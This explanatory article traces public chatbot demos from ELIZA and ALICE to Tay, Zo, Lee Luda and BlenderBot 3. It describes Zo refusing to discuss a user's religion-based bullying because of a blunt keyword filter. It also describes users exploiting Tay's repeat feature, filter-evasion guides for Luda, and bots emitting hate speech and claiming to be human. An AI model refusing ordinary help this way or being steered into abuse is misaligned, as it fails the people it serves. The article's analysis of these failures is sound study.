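# Public research demos of AI chatbots: what labs learned from them, why some were withdrawn, and what replaced them

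## What is a public research demo, and where did the practice begin?

A public research demo is an AI system that anyone may use while its makers still call it research and study how people use it. Most have been chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. The practice took hold in the 1990s, when the World Wide Web let a researcher with one computer offer a program to thousands of strangers. Large companies adopted it later, with bigger systems and much bigger audiences. Some of their demos closed within days, while others ran for years.

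That definition excludes invitation-only systems, whose makers hear only from the people they thought to invite. It also excludes systems presented as finished, because that presentation gives users reason to rely on them. A research label should discourage such reliance, though it may not. Finally, the definition excludes chatbots whose conversations nobody reads or counts, because their makers learn nothing from them.

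### How a demo differs from other trials

The usual alternative to a public demo is to pay crowdworkers a fee per task to talk to a system or judge its replies. The lab can then decide what they talk about and for how long, such as films for ten turns. Organic users come for their own reasons, and researchers call their conversations organic data. These users may ask for help with homework, switch to Spanish halfway through or swear at the program.

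In a closed trial, the lab chooses who takes part, though participants can often talk about whatever they like. *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) reports a five-month closed trial in which 80 participants held 281 conversations with an experimental assistant. A staged release opens a system to larger and larger groups, with a check at each step, so it may start as a closed trial and end open to the public.

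A product launch offers a system as ready for use, often for money. The company may well study its customers' conversations too, so a launch differs from a demo mainly in what the makers tell the public about how ready the system is. The distinction is less clear for a research preview, a lab's label for an early release offered to gather feedback. Some previews, including ChatGPT, became products. Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive systems early to learn from their use.

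All of these let outside users try a system. Pre-release evaluation is any testing done before outside users have access. It includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, and deployment simulation, in which the developer runs past user conversations through an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. Developers often publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and tests.

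### What a lab gains, and where the gains conflict

A lab that opens a demo hopes to collect conversations, to discover failures and to get some publicity for its work.

Public demos let labs collect conversations between people and machines, which are hard to get any other way. Existor's *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016) mentions that Google had built a chatbot on 5.5 million movie subtitles. Existor, the company behind the chatbot Cleverbot, had by then kept about 1.4 billion real exchanges between users and its own chatbot, and was offering the data to outside machine learning projects. Public demos also reveal failures, because a large crowd wants many different things, including some that the makers never thought to try.

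Publicity can help a demo collect more feedback. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), Amazon's account of the second year of its Alexa Prize chatbot contest, describes promoting the bots through customer emails, social media and blogs to get as much feedback as possible.

But more users don't always mean better data. *When users get mean these chatbots sass back* (Experience Magazine, 2020) quotes Steve Worswick, who made the chatbot Mitsuku, complaining about the obscene talk it attracted. He says a log of 20 entries, all the same swear word, "was of no use to me". Adversarial conversations, in which the user is abusive or tries to provoke bad output, are poor examples of how to talk, but they can be quite valuable to someone looking for failures because the users are doing red-teaming for free.

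A lab can ban abusive users or add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe and can block a reply. Either step should lead to cleaner conversations and fewer embarrassing screenshots, but the lab will see less of how the chatbot itself fails unless it records what it blocked.

Publicity and the search for failures also conflict because strangers are the first to see a demo's failures and can post them online before the lab notices. In a pre-release evaluation, the lab's own testers see failures first.

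### How the early chatbots used their conversations

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which usually counts as the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. It followed fixed rules and learned nothing from the people who talked to it. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program scans a sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and tries that keyword's templates until one fits. It then builds a reply from the pieces of the sentence. For example, a rule can turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days". The same rule works for any words that follow "I am". When the program finds no keyword, it may give a stock reply such as "Please go on".

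Weizenbaum called a set of keywords and rules a script, and conversations did not change the script. The program discarded nearly everything users typed, keeping only a few reworked sentences that it could use later when it had no better response. Weizenbaum imagined a successor, though, that would "converse with many people and learn something from each of them".

Users could change ELIZA, but only by deliberately editing its rules. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) got an early version of the original code running again and found a complete teaching mode in it. A user who types a plus sign leaves the conversation and can then add or replace rules and save the result as a new script. The researchers demonstrated this by adding a rule for sentences that begin with "hi" and then editing the answer, so that "hi to the cats of the world" produced "goodbye to the cats of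 the world".

ELIZA was built for research, but it doesn't really qualify as a public research demo. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types. His evidence includes the wording of the 1966 paper and an outline in Weizenbaum's archive of planned experiments, which Weizenbaum never carried out. The program ran on an MIT computer that only about 30 people could use at a time, and the wider public encountered ELIZA through copies made by other people. Lane and colleagues trace one that spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and another that a computer magazine printed in 1977 for hobbyists to type in at home. Weizenbaum had no way to study what people said to those copies.

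Richard Wallace's ALICE, from 1995, fits the definition much better. Wallace (2009) writes in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* that the web offered the first chance to run an AI experiment in which thousands or even millions of people tested the system repeatedly. He retells the story of an MIT secretary who was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read her conversations with ELIZA, though his own project relied on reading such logs.

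ALICE works much as ELIZA did, but with about 41,000 rules instead of around 200. Each rule pairs a pattern with a reply, and a pattern may contain an asterisk that stands for any words. Wallace had a new way of deciding which rules to write. His software saved the inputs that had matched only a pattern with an asterisk, and proposed a narrower pattern one word longer.

For example, ALICE had a loose pattern for anything beginning "I need help", which it answered with a request to rephrase it as a question. If somebody typed "I need help installing Linux", the software could propose a new pattern for sentences beginning "I need help installing". The person in charge, whom Wallace calls the botmaster, could then write a reply for it, skip it or delete it. Wallace calls this procedure targeting.

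Targeting works because people keep typing the same things. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words that users typed to ALICE, so a botmaster who dealt with the most common inputs first could handle much of what users said. Wallace argues against guessing in advance what people will ask, because humans are "notoriously bad at predicting" it. Later labs would make the same basic argument for public demos of much larger systems. ALICE's wins in 2000 and 2001 in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most humanlike program, show that it did better than its rivals, but not that log reading was the reason, since hundreds of volunteers also worked on it.

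Rollo Carpenter, a British programmer, built Jabberwacky, a chatbot with no botmaster. It stores what users type and uses those lines as replies to other users. It went online in 1996 or 1997 (accounts differ) and became Cleverbot in 2006.

Existor explains the method by starting from an empty database. The first user types "hello". The program stores this as a way to open a conversation and answers "hello", the only line it has. The user then types "how are you?", which the program stores as something to say after "hello". It now has two lines to choose from, both from the user. Once it has millions of lines, the program compares the whole current conversation with past ones and picks the line that seems to fit best.

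In The Register's *Do Artificial Intelligence Chatbots look like their programmers?* (2006), Carpenter calls the program an imitator of other people's intelligence and insists that it contains no pre-programmed tricks. It had 11 million lines then. By early 2016, according to Existor, Cleverbot was taking in between 4 and 7 million new exchanges a day and drawing its replies from a working set of 279 million. Cleverbot could not fully handle non-Latin alphabets until late 2014, but about a year later it had nearly 40,000 entries in Greek, almost all of them learned from users.

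In 2015 Existor also began to train a language model on these conversations. A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. After "what is your", "name" and "age" are both likely. The model produces text by choosing a word, adding it to the text and repeating, so a reply no longer has to be a line that an earlier user typed. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a large body of text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as the better conversations from a demo.

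A user can steer a language model within a conversation because each new word depends on the words before it. In the simplest arrangement, the next person's conversation starts afresh, and the model learns from the first user's words only if the developer later trains it on them.

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams, in 2016 and first ran it in 2017. The teams built chatbots, which Amazon called socialbots, and the public rated them. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) describes the goal as a bot that could keep up a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes and earn at least 4 out of 5 from the people who talked to it.

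Anyone with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and get one of 15 bots at random, according to *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018). Afterwards, Alexa asked users to rate from one to five stars how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again, and invited comments for its team. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports over a million conversations during the first contest. The teams received the conversations as well as the ratings.

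The random assignment makes this resemble an A/B test, in which a developer gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results. It meant a team couldn't do better by attracting friendlier users. However, the ratings were optional, and only some users gave one. They also measured whether somebody wanted to talk to the bot again, so a bot could score well by being pleasant even when it was wrong. Amazon didn't rely on user ratings for everything. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) records that three independent judges evaluated the finalists in 2017.

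*Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's paper on the first contest, reports that the bots' ratings improved by about 24% between May and November. Public feedback probably helped, since the teams had it while they worked. But every team had it, so there was no comparison group, and six months of ordinary engineering would presumably have raised the ratings somewhat anyway.

### What a hostile user could change

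Someone who wanted ELIZA to insult its next user could not do it by typing insults into the conversation. They would have to enter the teaching mode, rewrite the rules and save them, and the next user would have to load that script.

With ALICE, the botmaster would have seen the insult in a log. Wallace writes that many such users tried to sabotage the bot with false information. He compares a machine that learns from the public without supervision to a child sent out to learn language on the street. ALICE did store some facts from its conversations automatically, such as a user's name, but it kept them separate for each user. A user's sentence became a reply to other people only if the botmaster added it. The drawback is that somebody has to write all those replies.

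The attack can work on Cleverbot because the program draws its replies from the same store that holds users' lines, so a line typed by one person can reach another without anyone approving it. Carpenter once called the program a "conversational Wikipedia" in Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*. The comparison is generous, since Wikipedia's readers can see a bad edit and undo it.

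Existor's filters kept most swearing and explicit sexual references out of the working set, largely by checking lines against hand-compiled lists. Existor acknowledges that these lists were more complete for English than for most other languages. Such lists also miss falsehoods and insults made of ordinary words. The number of lines offered some protection too, since any one of 279 million would seldom come up. A coordinated group could presumably have more influence, although the filters also favored lines that weren't repetitive.

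The researcher Antonella De Angeli studied Jabberwacky's conversations and found that 11% were pornographic, even though Carpenter had programmed it to avoid sexual terms, as Tony Tysome reported in Times Higher Education. This figure doesn't measure how often Jabberwacky repeated one user's obscenities to another.

In the Alexa Prize, a hostile user could give a good bot one star. In 2018 that could matter a little, because customer ratings determined the finalists. But *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* notes that teams had to keep their bots anonymous. Anonymity and random assignment would have made it hard to target a particular team. Ratings also don't add text to a bot's replies. If a team had fed users' sentences straight back into its bot, it would have had the same problem as Cleverbot.

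Fine-tuning a language model on users' conversations is close to Wallace's method if people check the examples first. If software takes the examples from the logs unchecked, a hostile user can influence later replies much as with Cleverbot, but only after the developer releases the newly trained version.

A chatbot can also reuse old replies and still have people check them. Evorus, the assistant from the closed trial with 80 participants, searched its past conversations for replies that might fit a new message. Crowdworkers, with some help from an automatic voter, then had to approve a reply before the user saw it. With five workers present, two votes in favor and none against were enough. Huang and colleagues contrast this with Microsoft's Tay, which users manipulated once they realized it mimicked them, and report no such manipulation of Evorus. Their design probably does make an attack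 harder, but the 80 participants may not have included anyone who wanted to try.

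## Why were the chatbots Tay and Lee Luda withdrawn?

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in March 2016, about 16 hours after launch, because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, suspended its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 after less than three weeks. Luda had also insulted minorities, and the public had learned that Scatter Lab built it from people's private messages. Both companies had tested their chatbots with people before launch, but later admitted they had not prepared for what the public did.

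### Tay's day on Twitter

Tay came from Microsoft's research arm and its search engine, Bing (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Its stated purpose, quoted by Motherboard, was to "experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding". That makes it a public research demo, though Microsoft also wanted it to be fun. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes a persona modeled on an American woman aged 18 to 24, for an audience of the same age. Microsoft trained Tay partly on the banter of improvisational comedians, and one of its researchers told a reporter that Tay was "really designed to be entertainment". A post on the blog Ftrain (2016) expressed suspicion that Microsoft mostly wanted publicity.

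Tay posted its first tweet on the morning of March 23, 2016. It could tell jokes, share horoscopes, play games and comment on selfies. Users soon moved the conversation to race and politics. Within hours Tay had praised Hitler, called the Moon landings a hoax and sworn about Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already the target of an online harassment campaign. It also repeated a white supremacist slogan when a user asked it to. Neff and Nagy count more than 93,000 tweets, or nearly 100 a minute over the 16 hours before Microsoft locked the account.

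Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized. Five days after that, Tay started tweeting again. Microsoft said it had switched the account on by accident during testing, and it quickly took Tay offline a second time.

### What Microsoft had tested

Peter Lee's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), is Microsoft's main public account of how it evaluated Tay before release. Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups" and stress-tested Tay "under a variety of conditions". Microsoft had also run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014.

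According to Lee, Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked one. "A coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay," he wrote, and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He didn't name the vulnerability. He also didn't say how many people took part in the user studies or what the stress testers had tried, so outsiders can't really judge how good the tests were.

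User studies are a good way to find out whether people enjoy a chatbot, but most participants have no reason to keep trying to make it praise Hitler. If the stress tests included any red-teaming, the testers either never asked Tay to repeat an offensive sentence or saw it comply and didn't think that mattered.

### Did Tay learn to be offensive?

There is little evidence that Tay changed as a result of its conversations, although the popular account is that Twitter users taught it to be racist in a day.

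Tay did not need to learn anything to post some of its worst tweets. Neff and Nagy cite press reports that people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan had told each other about a feature that made Tay repeat whatever they typed. A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without storing it or saying it to anyone else. Tay's praise of Hitler may also have started this way, since O'Reilly quotes a Guardian report that described users encouraging Tay to repeat variations on "Hitler was right".

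Tay also produced offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating charged remarks of its own. A chatbot can do that without learning anything after its launch if the material was already in its training data. *TayAndYou*, an analysis by the machine learning researcher Smerity, argues that this is what happened. It shows that one of Tay's wittier replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and asserts that most of the replies that drew attention, including offensive ones, were near copies of old text. Smerity also points out that Tay's photo-commenting feature had only a small stock of remarks, so a user could keep submitting pictures until a flattering remark landed on a picture of Hitler.

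Smerity concludes that Tay may not have learned from its Twitter conversations at all, but admits this is a guess because Microsoft had given no details of the model. The copying fits Neff and Nagy's description of XiaoIce and Tay as programs that store past conversations, search them and rank the possible answers. But such a program could still have learned during the day by adding new lines to its store, as Jabberwacky did.

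Tay repeated things on request and reused old text, but we don't know whether its users changed it. Clear evidence of learning would be an offensive line that first appeared in one user's conversation on March 23 and that Tay later said, unprompted, to someone else. None of these accounts includes such a case, though Microsoft has the logs and could presumably check.

### Why XiaoIce was a poor guide

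XiaoIce must have looked like strong evidence that Tay would be safe. By 2016 it had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations, according to Neff and Nagy. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, and often told it "I love you". But users had never abused it the way they abused Tay, according to Motherboard.

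But those conversations took place mainly on the Chinese services Weibo and WeChat, which Neff and Nagy describe as less public than Twitter. Someone who tricks a chatbot into saying something vile in a private chat has to take a screenshot and find an audience for it. Tay's replies were public tweets under Microsoft's name. Twitter also had a well-known harassment problem, and some of Tay's attackers were 4chan users who did this sort of thing for amusement. If hardly anyone in those ten billion conversations was attacking the chatbot, they provide little evidence of how a chatbot responds to attacks.

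Neff and Nagy think the two platforms' features don't fully explain the difference, and they stress what people imagined each chatbot was for. XiaoIce's users treated it as somebody to confide in, while many of Tay's users treated it as a toy to break or as a reflection of what people online are really like.

They also overstate how clean the comparison is when they write that "the same code" behaved well in China and badly in the United States. For Tay, Microsoft changed the language, training data, platform and users all at once, and if Smerity is right, the data caused much of the trouble. Even a perfect record in China couldn't have shown Microsoft which of these changes was dangerous.

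### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that even if Microsoft couldn't predict the particular attack on Tay, it should have expected Tay to do something it hadn't predicted, and reduced that risk before launch. Their argument concerns learning software, which they define as any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. The public gets ordinary software in the form that testers approved, but learning software keeps changing after release, so its developers can't be confident how it will behave. The three had been making this point since 2008.

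They also reject the defense that Microsoft acted fast. They write that taking Tay down was a reaction, and that it isn't clear whether Microsoft was reacting to the tweets or to the public's complaints about them. They say people should have monitored Tay closely during its first 24 hours, so that the public saw none of the offensive tweets and the attackers never found out whether they were succeeding.

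To achieve that, somebody would have had to approve every tweet before it went out, much as crowdworkers approved Evorus's replies. This was possible even at Tay's speed. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per tweet, 100 tweets a minute would have kept about 17 reviewers busy at a time. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, or it could have made Tay slower.

Miller and colleagues want developers of learning software to accept four duties. Developers should control the setting in which the software first learns, using consenting volunteers. They should submit to better regulation, including something like the review boards that universities use for research on people, which Miller and colleagues think would probably have objected to Tay. They should be open about what is still unknown about the system, and they should test and filter it more, and for longer, than ordinary software.

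Candid, a social media app whose learning software scored people's posts and held back the nasty ones, has been offered as a model. It seems a weak example, because the software avoided Tay's failure only by never having to hold a conversation.

A bigger problem is that the argument holds only if Tay was learning. If Tay just repeated what users told it to and reused old tweets, then Microsoft tested essentially the same version it released, and the unpredictability of learning software doesn't explain what went wrong. That would reflect worse on Microsoft, because its testers could have found both faults by asking Tay to repeat a slur and searching the training data for mentions of Hitler.

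There had also been plenty of warning about how users might behave. Wallace had written about people trying to sabotage ALICE, and De Angeli and colleagues had published a 2001 paper on how rude people are to chatbots. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, thought Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because the state of the art was already higher, though she gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake.

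Neff and Nagy broadly accept that there was a coordinated attack on Tay, and blame "a group of organized users" together with Twitter's culture. Their evidence for the attack comes from journalists. Their own study covers 1,000 tweets about Tay, each by a different user, posted in the two weeks after its launch. It doesn't include the conversations in which people provoked Tay, so it can't show how many people joined in or how organized they were.

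Neff and Nagy's study shows how people assigned blame for Tay's behavior. Some comments described Tay as a victim, an innocent program that Twitter or millennials had corrupted. Others described it as a threat and compared it to the machines in the Terminator films. Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfying. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for the idea that a chatbot's design and its users together produce its behavior.

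Users and Microsoft both seem to have contributed to Tay's failure, but only Microsoft could have prevented it. The company could have removed the repeat feature in an afternoon, whereas nobody could have controlled 4chan's users. Peter Lee's account of an attack can therefore be true and still be a poor excuse, and he more or less conceded this by taking full responsibility.

### Zo, the cautious successor

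Microsoft released another English-speaking chatbot, Zo, in December 2016. It launched on Kik, a private messaging app, so attackers would not have the public audience that Tay's attackers had. Microsoft also set Zo to avoid politics and religion. If a user brought up either, Zo changed the subject or declined to continue.

Critics found these limits both too weak and too strict. In 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in answer to a question about health care. The following year Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin complained in Quartz that Zo shut down whenever a user mentioned certain words, whatever the user meant by them. Zo responded sympathetically when she said she was being bullied, but when she said it was for being Muslim, Zo replied that it didn't want to chat about religion.

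A keyword filter can't distinguish insults from people's descriptions of their own lives, so it makes the chatbot less useful to the people the insults would have hurt. Microsoft closed Zo in 2019.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It promoted Luda as people's first AI friend and didn't call it research, so this was a product launch rather than a public research demo. The company later used the word "research" in court. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) reports that Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers.

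Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* dates the first major controversy to December 30, within a week of Luda's launch, when a user of a mostly male forum posted about sexualizing Luda. Others wrote guides to getting sexual replies past its filters. Users then found that Luda would insult minorities when asked its opinion of them. It said it hated lesbians and found them "creepy", and it called priority seats for pregnant women "disgusting". Scatter Lab at first defended itself, saying that Luda filtered certain keywords and needed more time to learn. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reports that the company announced it was suspending the service on January 11, 19 days after launch.

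Luda did not learn from conversations after its release, according to Oh, so the many users who believed they had trained it to talk like this were mistaken. A user could steer Luda within a chat, but its replies came from material that Scatter Lab had supplied.

That material was private messages. Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analyzed people's chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Science of Love estimated from a chat whether the other person was romantically interested. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users, and built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Luda answered each user by picking a message from this database.

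When Luda said something hateful, it was probably repeating a sentence that a real woman had once sent, and she may not have meant anything hateful by it. "I hate them, they are creepy" is harmless when written about spiders, but it becomes hate speech when a program selects it as the answer to a question about lesbians. Scatter Lab could have read the whole database looking for hateful messages and still missed that one.

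Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* that about 2,000 people tested Luda for six months before the launch. The company picked out biased and violent words from those conversations and banned Luda from using them. Kim concedes that this was "insufficient", because 820,000 people later talked to Luda and there are so many ways to tempt a chatbot into saying something discriminatory.

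The numbers support him. Suppose one user in 10,000 would stumble on a particular fault. A trial with 2,000 people has only about an 18% chance of revealing it, but among 820,000 users roughly 80 will find it, and any of them can publicize it with a screenshot. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. A handful of testers assigned to provoke the chatbot would very likely have thought to ask it about lesbians or disabled people and found the problem in a day. The trial also used volunteers in a limited setting, which is roughly what Miller and colleagues recommend for the early stages of learning software. The result suggests that such a setting offers little protection unless some of the volunteers are trying to cause trouble.

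### The privacy ruling

Tay's failure embarrassed Microsoft, but Luda's also led to a government investigation, which South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened on January 12, 2021. On April 28, the commission found eight violations of the country's privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. This was the commission's first penalty against an AI company for careless use of personal data.

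The main question was whether users had consented. People who signed up for the two apps had accepted terms that mentioned "new service development", but the commission ruled that nobody could have guessed from this phrase that their messages to a partner would be used for a chatbot. Oh adds that even valid consent would have covered only one side of each conversation, since the other person had never signed up.

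The commission also found that Scatter Lab hadn't removed or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists other violations, including collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also posted 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, with 22 first names and 34 locations still in them.

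It is less clear how much personal information Luda itself revealed. Oh writes that it disclosed real names, addresses and bank accounts to other users. Kim denies this. He told Chae that the company had stripped letters and numbers from the database, and that 19 of the 20 or so controversial screenshots were doctored or partly blurred. His claim about the database and the commission's finding may both be true, since the commission was describing the messages used for training and Kim seems to mean those Luda could send.

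Experts disagreed about the case, and the commission's chairman said it had provoked more intense debate than ever before. But the penalty came to only about 170 won (15 US cents) per person when spread over 600,000 people.

The Seoul Eastern District Court was much harsher in a civil suit brought by a group of users, ruling in their favor in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* records that Scatter Lab argued it had disguised people's identities well enough, and that it didn't need consent because training the chatbot was "scientific research". The court rejected both defenses and awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reported that July that the company had appealed. If the ruling stands, Korean companies that train commercial chatbots on private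 messages will find it hard to avoid asking permission by calling the work research.

### Luda's return

Scatter Lab says it erased the old databases and asked users of Science of Love for consent again. It also designed the new version of Luda to write its own sentences instead of sending stored ones, which should make it much harder for a stranger's message to turn up in somebody else's chat. Because context can make an innocent sentence discriminatory, the company had three people judge each example when it labeled its data.

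In August 2022, Scatter Lab published an ethics checklist written with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups, and it released Luda 2.0 later that year. Oh criticizes the checklist for dealing mainly with data and training, covering sexual harassment in a single vague sentence, and omitting the decision to present the chatbot as a young woman. In answer to that criticism, Kim says that women in their twenties and thirties developed Luda and that the company never designed it for harassment.

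Scatter Lab has since built Zeta, a chat platform used mainly by teenagers and young adults. In a review of Zeta, *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults*, Asia Economy wrote that the ethical guidelines the company drew up after Luda "still seem insufficient".

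## What can a lab learn from the conversations a demo collects?

In August 2022, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 began repeating antisemitic stereotypes within days of its launch, but Meta wanted the conversations and left it running. It later published more than 353,000 of them and described how it had used them to train a better chatbot. Its results suggest that a lab can learn a lot from what people say to a chatbot, but much less from their ratings unless it also pays people to judge a sample of the messages.

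### How Meta set up the demo

BlenderBot 3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could search the web and keep notes on what a user had told it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in the technical report *BlenderBot 3* that Meta put the model on a public website because conversations with crowdworkers are expensive to collect in large numbers and may not reflect what people want to talk about.

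Facebook researchers had tried something similar three years earlier. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated from each reply whether the other person was satisfied. When the person seemed satisfied, the chatbot saved the reply as an example to imitate; otherwise it apologized and asked what it should have said. The chatbot improved, but everyone who talked to it was a crowdworker told to chat naturally.

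BlenderBot 3 was available in English to adults in the United States. Meta placed ads to bring people in, according to the project's web page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*. Visitors first had to accept terms that let Meta release their conversations for research. Each chat also had a sharing box, ticked by default, which users could untick to keep that conversation out of the data. A pre-ticked box is a fairly weak form of consent, but these users had a much better idea of what they were agreeing to than the people whose messages went into Lee Luda.

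Every message from the chatbot came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

A safety classifier and a keyword list checked users' messages, as well as the chatbot's replies before users saw them. If either found a problem, the chatbot changed the subject. It also had prepared answers for a few topics, such as self-harm and Covid. The model didn't learn while people were using it, because Meta planned to retrain it later in large batches.

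Before the launch, Meta ran the model through standard safety tests without the classifier or the keyword list. In harmless conversations, automatic tools flagged about 1% of its replies as unsafe. When the other speaker's messages were unsafe and worded to be hard to catch, the tools flagged almost 28%. So Meta had some idea of what hostile users might get the model to say, and was relying on its filters to stop them.

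Meta also tried the demo on people who came through the ads. They flagged about 15 of the chatbot's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. Meta's announcement for the general public, *BlenderBot 3*, presented this as "only 0.16%".

### The first week

The demo opened on Friday, August 5. By Monday, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the chatbot repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. According to *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022), the chatbot told CNN that Donald Trump was still president, that it was "alive" and "human", and that it had an Asian wife. In other chats it claimed to be a plumber. It called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both "a good businessman" and "a bad person", depending on who asked.

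Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, responded that Monday in a note that now opens Meta AI's research announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the offensive replies "painful" to see, but argued that labs need public demos to make chatbots robust enough to become products. The demo had already collected 70,000 conversations, she wrote, and users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. She added that users had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, though this presumably deterred few of the people who wanted to.

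Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, thought Meta's defense was fair enough and remarked on how much had changed since Microsoft pulled Tay. He objected that only Americans could take part, which might leave later products with an American bias. The AI researcher Gary Marcus was more critical, telling Thorbecke that such systems "just don't understand the world that they're talking about".

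Meta kept the demo open, and it was still available early in 2023, according to Popular Science.

### Who talked to BlenderBot 3

The full release contains 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the portion collected by November 17, 2022, which has 227,637 conversations and about 5.2 million messages. The researchers divided the conversations into standard and adversarial ones and paid crowdworkers to rate a sample of messages from both groups. Three people rated each sampled message, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

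| | All | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 227,637 | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Users' messages rated good | 66.3% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Chatbot's messages rated good | 83.1% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Users' messages rated inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot's messages rated inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The chatbot got better ratings than the people talking to it, even in standard conversations. Its usual faults were ignoring what the user had just said, which it did in 6.4% of its messages, and making no sense, which it did in 6.0%.

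A conversation counted as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold that Xu and colleagues admit is fairly arbitrary. The average conversation had about 23 messages, so two flags were enough. With a 1% threshold, one flag is enough in any conversation of under 100 messages, and the adversarial share rises from 26% to 47%. Some of the gap between the two groups also follows from how they were defined, since the classifier identified adversarial conversations by looking for inappropriate messages. The demo clearly attracted many hostile users, but these data can't really settle whether they were a quarter of the total or nearly half.

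People were less adversarial in the small trial before the launch, which recruited users through ads, and they talked less about politics and about Meta itself. Xu and colleagues think news coverage and social media posts made a large difference. Stories about the chatbot's offensive replies probably attracted people who wanted to provoke such replies themselves. Luda's early testers had also been a poor guide to how later users would behave.

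### What user reports miss

Meta's figures of 0.16% and 0.11% measure how often users complained. The crowdworkers' ratings better indicate how often the chatbot said something inappropriate. Their figure of 1.1% is about seven times the 0.16% Meta announced at launch.

The chatbot sent 2.76 million messages in the period that Xu and colleagues studied, so a rate of 1.1% means about 30,000 were inappropriate. This estimate is rough because the crowdworkers found only about 70 inappropriate messages among the roughly 6,200 they rated. The true total could easily be anywhere from 23,000 to 38,000.

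Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate. Crowdworkers checked them all and rated 45.8% good, which leaves about 1,230 that they agreed were bad in some way. Even if all of those were inappropriate, users would have flagged only about 4% of the chatbot's inappropriate messages.

Researchers often summarize this kind of result in a score called F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are bad, which here is at most 54%. Recall is the share of bad messages that somebody or something flagged, here at most about 4%. The formula is:

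F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, though Xu and colleagues multiply it by 100. It stays close to the lower of the two measures, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or only a few obvious cases. The users' flags would score about 7.5 out of 100 at best.

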